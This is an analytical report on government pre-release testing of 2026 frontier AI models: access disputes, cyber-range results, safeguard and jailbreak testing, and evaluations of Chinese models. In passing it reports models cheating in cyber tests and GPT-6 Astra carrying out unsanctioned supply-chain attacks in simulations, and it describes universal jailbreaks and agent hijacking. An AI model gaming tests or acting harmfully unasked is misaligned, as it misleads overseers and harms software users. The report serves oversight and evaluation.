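On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it formed around the original Mythos. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before the launch and that comparable American organisations had access. On 9 September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed the report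 and British officials' fear of a protectionist trend among American developers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the reports of 2024, unless it covers only the period after early testing became routine. Skipping the tests was certainly a break with Anthropic's recent practice. In June, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release.

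Anthropic didn't explain why it had left AISI out. Its launch announcement said only that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The British government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had run pre-release tests on GPT-6 Astra only the week before. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the withheld model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI.

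On 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Neither company would comment.

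The White House gave its reason only through an unnamed official. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for models that are good at finding software flaws, because the first government to run one gets a head start on patching. The official also told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

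AISI tested Astra before its release, and apparently did the same for the Mythos and Fable models that came out in June. Those cases are compatible with a rule that the US tests first, as long as the American review ended early enough to leave AISI some time. Under such a rule, AISI would more often have less time to test a model than miss the model entirely. If a developer has fixed its launch date, each extra day that American officials take leaves AISI one day less.

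The administration changed its mind in October. According to a Telegraph report dated 11 October, which Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration. The White House gave Reuters no explanation. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents, and Reuters treated the two decisions as signs of a softer attitude to AI safety.

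Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it reflects when the public found out. The White House must have made its request before 24 September, and the Telegraph's report came 40 days after Mythos 5.1 was released. The reversal also only allowed developers to share models, so they could still refuse.

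AISI's access therefore depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies. Washington could press a developer to withhold a model even if the developer wanted British testing and had signed an agreement to allow it. A British law compelling access might not have solved this, since the company could then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, concluded that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". That seems too strong given how quickly the White House backed down, but the episode shows that AISI can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

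Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If American testing replaces British testing, the larger loss for readers may be getting no results at all, because CAISI has recently published no reports on particular models.

The refusal to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 is, on its own, weak evidence about the model. A developer may withhold a model that worries it, but American organisations had access to this one, and US policy is a more likely explanation than fear of what AISI might find. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners is much stronger evidence that the model has dangerous capabilities.

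On 29 September, during the dispute, AI companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If a company publishes its auditor's findings, the public could learn something about how well it follows its own procedures. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and hiring one gives neither AISI nor CAISI a right to see a model.

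### The European Union

The EU AI Office has been able to compel an evaluation since 2 August 2026, but it appears not to have published one. Four months is a short time for a procedure that normally starts with requests for documents, and the Office could have made such a request without outsiders knowing. The lack of a published evaluation is therefore weak evidence about whether the Office will use its powers, and no evidence about the safety of the models on sale.

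In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of negotiations with Anthropic, according to The Next Web. This is the only European test of a Mythos model on record. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. When testing began, Mythos 5 was about three months old, and ENISA still had no access to its successor.

The Office's powers may not have helped with the successor, Mythos 5.1, either. They apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Whether that puts it outside the Act is a legal question, but a developer that keeps a model out of Europe could at least argue that it does. So far, there seem to be no published results from compulsory tests to compare with the voluntary ones.

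### Which 2026 models have a published government test

The table below covers the OpenAI and Anthropic models of 2026 for which testers' access is best documented. "None known" means that no published result has come to light, though one may exist. The entry for Mythos 5 refers to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October about an incident during one of its own tests in July. The study covers how the model behaved in one kind of situation and doesn't replace a general pre-release report.

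| Model | Release in 2026 | Government testing before release | Published government result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | AISI | Yes, in April |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Yes | Yes, at least in part |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | AISI, according to a minister | Study of a later incident, in October |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | AISI, according to a minister | None known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | US government review | A comparison in AISI's December report on Astra |
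| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not AISI; US organisations had access | None known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Unclear | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | AISI and the US government | Yes, from AISI in December |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not AISI | None known |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not AISI | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Unclear | Yes, from AISI in December |

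The reports about the 22 September models are less certain than the table suggests. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the White House's request as covering them, but neither company confirmed this. AISI may also have tested them later through the public service. It couldn't do the same with Mythos 5.1 because British organisations had no access to that model.

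Six of the 12 models have some published government result, though two of those six have only a study of one incident or a comparison in a report about other models. Suppose testers had found a certain capability in four of the six. Between four and ten of the 12 models (33% to 83%) could then have it, depending on how many of the other six do. Some of the missing results are due to American security policy, which is strictest about the models with the strongest cyber skills, so a reader can't safely narrow the range by assuming that the other six resemble the first six.

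Gaps in what AISI can test and publish affect comparisons between companies most. Since September, AISI has published results on two of OpenAI's strongest models and none on Anthropic's models from the same months. A count of alarming findings would mostly reflect which company's models AISI had been able to test and write about, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI's models are more dangerous at hacking.

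The gaps also make statements about trends out of date. AISI's December report appeared about three months after Astra, and by then OpenAI had released a stronger version. If the most capable models are missing from the published results or are added late, a graph of those results will lag behind what AI can do. The latest published government finding is therefore best treated as a minimum for the current state of the art.

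One well-run test is enough to establish that some model can break into a hardened network. Showing that no model on the market can do a certain dangerous thing would require good null results for all of them, and half of the models in the table have no published government results.

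## What the published capability and safeguard tests show

AISI's tests of hacking ability are the easiest government results to follow over time. Between March and December 2026, AISI tested a series of models on simulated company networks, and for most models it published the number of attempts and successes. Readers can use these figures to compare models and see how long a reassuring result stayed true.

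### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build as a target. The testers give the model a goal, such as taking control of the whole network, and tools for running commands, then leave it to work alone. The model must find the machines on the network, break into one, use what it finds there to reach the next, and recover when something fails. The AI Security Institute says its ranges measure whether a model can plan and sustain a long attack from start to finish. The institute measures single skills with separate, narrower tasks, such as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

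AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Each run on The Last Ones has one score for the number of steps the model completed and another for whether it reached the end. Each run also has a budget of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and ends when the budget runs out, even if the model is close to finishing.

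Scoring takes little judgement, because the model either controls a machine or doesn't. That should keep false alarms rare, although *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's list of its posts, includes a July post about models cheating in its cyber tests.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Seven models | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | None |
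| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in AISI's May post) |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
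| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

### The tests of spring 2026

The seven models in the March report didn't all get the same number of runs or the same token budget. A chart in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, covers Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and seven other models, presumably the same seven. On The Last Ones, the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had ten runs each with a budget of 10 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. GPT-5.3 Codex had ten runs up to 10 million and five up to 100 million. Only Claude Opus 4.6 had ten runs at 100 million.

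Five failures are weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that solves a range in one run out of five, on average, will fail five times in a row 33% of the time and ten times in a row 11% of the time. The models were also still making progress when their budgets ran out. The number of steps completed was more informative than the pass rate here, because no model solved the range, but the best one, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of the 32 steps.

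Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, it completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network three times. Those three runs account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far beyond Opus 4.6. Much of the advance therefore came from the three complete runs. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

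Three successes in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true success rate. The exact rate matters less if an attacker can keep retrying, because one success is enough, and at 30% per attempt, ten independent attempts would almost always include one. On a real network, though, retrying is risky because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

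The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's test ranges, had no defenders to alert. The institute wrote that its ranges lacked defensive tools and that models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once given access to the network, but it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

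Suppose a model can complete all 32 steps, and defenders have the same chance of catching it at each one. If that chance is 1%, the model gets through unnoticed 72% of the time. If it is 10%, the model gets through 3% of the time. The test doesn't measure the chance of detection at any particular company, so nobody can convert a success rate on the range into the odds of success against a real network.

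Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, and AISI was careful about this result too. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the range, before reaching the industrial part the range is named after, so the failure didn't necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When a report mentions a failure, it is worth checking where the model stopped.

AISI reported on GPT-5.5 on 30 April. The model was the second to finish The Last Ones, in 2 runs out of 10 according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI gave the figure as 3 out of 10 without explaining the change. It may have rerun the test or corrected the scoring. A difference of one run hardly affects what a reader should believe, but it is a reason not to rank two models on such a small margin.

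The narrow tasks have the same problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On the expert tier, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, both well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. But Mythos Preview had scored 73% in AISI's own post earlier in the month. The set of tasks may have changed in between. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5, so these results don't establish which of the two was better at hacking.

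Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 succeeded on a network without active defences. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI believes that such skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and working autonomously. If so, a developer's statement that it didn't train a model to hack offers little reassurance, and even models not intended for security work need testing.

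A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version from the same model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it solved The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Taken alone, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, makes a real improvement much more likely.

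The null result held for only weeks before another version of the model, also called Mythos Preview, completed Cooling Tower. In April, "Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower" was a fair description of one version within one budget, but it was false as a claim about Anthropic's technology, or about AI in general, by the end of May.

### How fast the ability grows

AISI has also tried to express progress as a single trend. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the earlier rate.

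Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI left open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It could no longer settle this with its tasks, because only six of them take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. When a model passes every task, AISI can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the tasks can measure.

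The estimates have other weaknesses, most of which AISI acknowledges. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also kept the token limit low to compare old and new models, which understates what the newer ones can do. But the pace doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single one moves the pre-Mythos estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using a somewhat different selection of models. The pace is therefore better established than the ability of any particular model, and it limits how long a reader should rely on a null result. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models that failed a test a year ago could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as current models can.

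### Zero Energy

In April AISI had warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

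The most important difference from The Last Ones, the older range, is that AISI didn't plant a weakness for models to find. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own in a network that experts had reviewed for security. This is closer to a real attacker's task, but it also means that AISI couldn't be sure beforehand that the range was solvable. If every model had failed, a reader couldn't have known whether the models were too weak or the test was impossible.

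The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, and cost about $50. That run is useful for judging what the model can do at its best, but not for estimating what an attack would usually cost.

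Twelve successes out of 12 is much firmer evidence than three out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would get a perfect score only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%. Both Astra models got perfect scores, so the test can't show which is more reliable, but it does show that the newer one is faster and cheaper.

AISI also reported that the models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this approach on its ranges before. The observation is qualitative and harder to check than the success rate, but it fits with the network having no planted route, since a model that only knew how to apply standard techniques would have found less to exploit.

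### The conditions of the test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI has described switching off developers' cyber filters as standard in its tests, because it wants to measure the most a model can do. Someone who uses the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore get much less help with hacking from it than AISI did. The result applies more directly to people who don't face those safeguards, such as OpenAI's own staff, users OpenAI has approved for wider access, or a thief who stole the model.

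Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search through, so the size could have made the test easier or harder.

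A wrong setting gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. The test therefore provides almost no evidence that the models can break into such a network from outside, but the error hardly weakens the evidence that they can take over a hardened network from a foothold, which real attackers often get in other ways, such as by tricking an employee.

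AISI published the error along with the result it weakened, though it could have left the error out if it had wanted only an alarming headline. The next version of the range will separately test starting from outside and starting from a foothold, which should show how much difference the extra access made.

The models had no internet access, which made the test harder because they couldn't look up known attacks or download tools during a run. AISI had previously allowed internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

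AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' skill on networks like Zero Energy, since better prompts or larger budgets could only bring out more. But the models might do worse against a real company, where a security team might stop them early. AISI also says it can't precisely measure how much harder this range was than its earlier ones.

The Astra results show that the range is solvable, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative. But AISI points out that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The safest conclusion is that Sol is considerably less capable at this task than its successors, and it would be rash to conclude that it can't break into a hardened network.

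According to Constantin, AISI spent only four days, 10 to 13 November, testing GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. Such a short test would have been a serious weakness if it had ended in failure, but the model succeeded in every run, so more time could hardly have changed the main finding. The public could not read that finding until two weeks after the launch.

The first published comparison with other developers came on 8 December. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's Mythos 5 nor an open-weight Chinese model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and AISI notes that it isn't Anthropic's most capable model, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. A fair comparison would need Mythos 5.1, which AISI couldn't test before its launch.

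AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", and AISI says it has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. The people who designed the test knew more about its difficulty than almost anyone else and still underestimated the models, so readers have reason to be cautious about their own predictions of what AI won't be able to do next year.

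### Does AISI's result support OpenAI's rating?

Readers can compare the institute's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra with the developer's own description. OpenAI sorts models by risk under its Preparedness Framework, and the top level is "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

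Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. In the system card of 17 November, it said GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level. AISI says its results support the rating for both models, and cites the second criterion. This corroboration matters because OpenAI has a commercial reason to describe its models as powerful and also a reason to play down their dangers, whereas AISI ran its own test on its own network.

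The corroboration covers less than the word "Critical" might suggest. Zero Energy is not a real-world critical system, so the test provides only indirect evidence on the first criterion. Its support for the second depends on whether a network without a security team counts as a hardened target. AISI says its range followed many standard defensive practices, so a reasonable person could say it does, but someone who runs a well-staffed security team could reasonably disagree. The result "12 out of 12, safeguards off, with a foothold" describes what AISI found better than the rating does.

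### Testing the safeguards

Because AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, Zero Energy provides no evidence about how well they work. For protection, OpenAI trains the model to refuse certain requests, monitors conversations, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Only approved security users can get a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, through a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI monitors them too.

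The simplest safeguard test is to send a fixed set of harmful requests and count the refusals. Skilled testers can also search for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests. Finding one proves that a determined attacker can get past the protections, even if the refusal rate is high. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the next attacker may be more patient or inventive. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that finds universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Strong defences were therefore still breakable at that time, though developers may have improved them since.

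Safeguard results can also go out of date quickly, because a developer can fix a hole in a filter the day after testers find it. By contrast, a test in which a model broke into a network remains evidence of what that version could do. For each published flaw, readers therefore need to know what the testers found, whether the developer changed anything, and whether the testers then tried again.

AISI and CAISI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Both institutes found flaws in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI says it responded with fixes, some within a day. AISI posted about the collaborations on 13 September, and the developers' own accounts give more detail about particular flaws.

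The flaws probably existed, since OpenAI had little to gain by inventing holes in its own products, and it plausibly changed something quickly. The evidence that the repairs work is weaker, because neither institute appears to have published a retest. A patch can stop the exact attack a tester reported but leave a close variant open. The evidence is somewhat better for Anthropic, because the institutes attacked successive versions of its filters and so could check whether old attacks still worked. A published table of which attacks succeeded on which version would let outsiders check this too.

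### Safeguards in the 2026 system cards

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", based on its own offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". This wording doesn't separate the work of OpenAI's staff from that of outside testers, or finding flaws from fixing them, so a reader can't tell whether a government institute found anything or whether outsiders agree that the final version is more robust. OpenAI also says that it checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing. That is a sensible way to confirm that old flaws stay fixed, but it can't show how many new ones there are.

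OpenAI reports that on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement if the test set is fair. But OpenAI chose the set, and it may contain the kinds of attack that OpenAI had trained the model to resist.

An attacker can also try more than once. If five attempts were independent and as hard to refuse as those in OpenAI's tests, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 36% of the time, compared with 93% for Sol. The real figure for Astra could be lower, because the monitoring systems may catch what the model doesn't refuse and repeated attempts may get an account flagged. It could be higher if the attacker's attempts are harder to refuse than those in the tests. An outside test of all the safeguards together would help settle this, and the institutes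 have done that kind of testing before.

AISI reported a less favourable finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will use, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This test measured the model's behaviour, rather than its capabilities or how well its safeguards hold.

The two findings are compatible. OpenAI measured whether Astra refuses harmful requests from people, and AISI measured whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. A model can improve on the first and get worse on the second, so neither OpenAI's claim about jailbreaks nor AISI's post is enough to judge whether Astra is safer overall than its predecessors.

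Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company had then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want wider access. AISI's finding was about the model's abilities with safeguards off, and tighter safeguards don't remove those abilities. The Zero Energy test also doesn't show whether the new protections are good enough, since AISI ran it without them. There was a similar difficulty in the spring with OpenAI's updated safeguards for GPT-5.5, when outsiders had only the company's word that the final version was robust.

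Besides testing public-facing safeguards, AISI has stress-tested the monitors that AI companies use internally. It described early lessons from this work in July 2026. The work depends heavily on the companies' goodwill, because outsiders can't see these monitors without their help. Flaws in the monitors would also be sensitive to publish, so the published record is likely to leave out some of the testing.

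Safeguards on open-weight models are easier to study independently. In October AISI published a test of data filtering, which means removing dangerous material from a model's training data, as a safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the method effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", or further training by someone who has downloaded the model. This limit matters because anyone with the model can attempt such training, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies to repair them.

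## Government tests of Chinese models

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent and won't lose access by publishing a harsh result. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. CAISI has tested several of them since September 2025, and AISI has tested some of the same ones. Because these tests don't depend on the developer's consent, it is easier to look for another bias, in favour of the tester's own country. The US government wants American AI to outsell Chinese AI, and part of CAISI's job is to promote American AI.

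### The DeepSeek report of 2025

CAISI first compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, performed about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost.

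DeepSeek did worse on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, though the absolute rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models.

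The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's scores were more mixed. In December 2025 it published its November evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, alongside older models' scores on eight benchmarks. DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed GPT-5 on all eight but beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight, so someone who wanted to run a model on their own computers would often have done better with DeepSeek's.

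### The case against the report

Hartford calls the 2025 report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes "uncensored" open models, so he isn't neutral either, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He is wrong to complain that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models. The test included gpt-oss, though not well-known alternatives such as Llama and Mistral. His better point is that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak. NIST's summary gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models, so part of the security gap may be between open and closed models rather than between Chinese and American ones.

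CAISI's later safeguard tests leave some of the same doubt. CAISI tests closed American models with their developers' filters on, and Chinese models with no added filters. This matches what people get if they download a Chinese model and use it as is, but a company could add its own filters.

Hartford also objects that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not for American bias. This is fair, and more careful measurement wouldn't fix it, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The choice of subject was political even if the results were accurate. CAISI did become more precise about the bias it looked for. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, which would reassure a buyer who planned to use it in English.

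His last major complaint is that CAISI used private benchmarks, which nobody else can reproduce. Keeping some tests private makes sense because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. But readers then have to trust that the hidden tests are fair.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the hidden tests

Hidden tests mattered a lot in the next DeepSeek evaluation. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, but DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models that were only two months old.

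CAISI's conclusion suited the White House, which had said in a memorandum a week earlier that Chinese models built by distillation (training on another model's answers) only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months before but was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

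CAISI calculates the lag with a statistical method developed for school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

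V4 Pro's performance varied widely between tests, which a single overall score doesn't show. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within a point of it on graduate-level science questions, but was well behind on three other tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
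| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek hadn't reported results on any of the three tests. CAISI built the first two, and PortBench isn't public. V4 Pro's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. CAISI may have chosen tests that happen to suit American models, or DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on well-known tests. The ARC-AGI-2 result favours the second explanation, because the ARC Prize Foundation designed that test and the gap on it is about the same size.

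CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. A dated public list would let outsiders confirm this. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. This result contradicted the 2025 message about cost, and a body that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad could have left it out.

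### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favourable still. It describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, then four months old. The narrowing of the overall gap from eight months to six is hard to interpret, because CAISI dropped the abstract puzzles from its published results between the two reports.

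None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but CAISI's automated attacks broke it sooner than they broke the closed American models. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests. Without it, the scores would have been 5–10% lower. In its public summary, CAISI (2026) calls the safeguard results "mixed" and includes no statement from a minister.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to build an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). SaferAI, a nonprofit, found no refusals on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two results are compatible if the model refuses mainly when a request openly states a malicious purpose. In any case, whoever downloads the model can remove its refusals.

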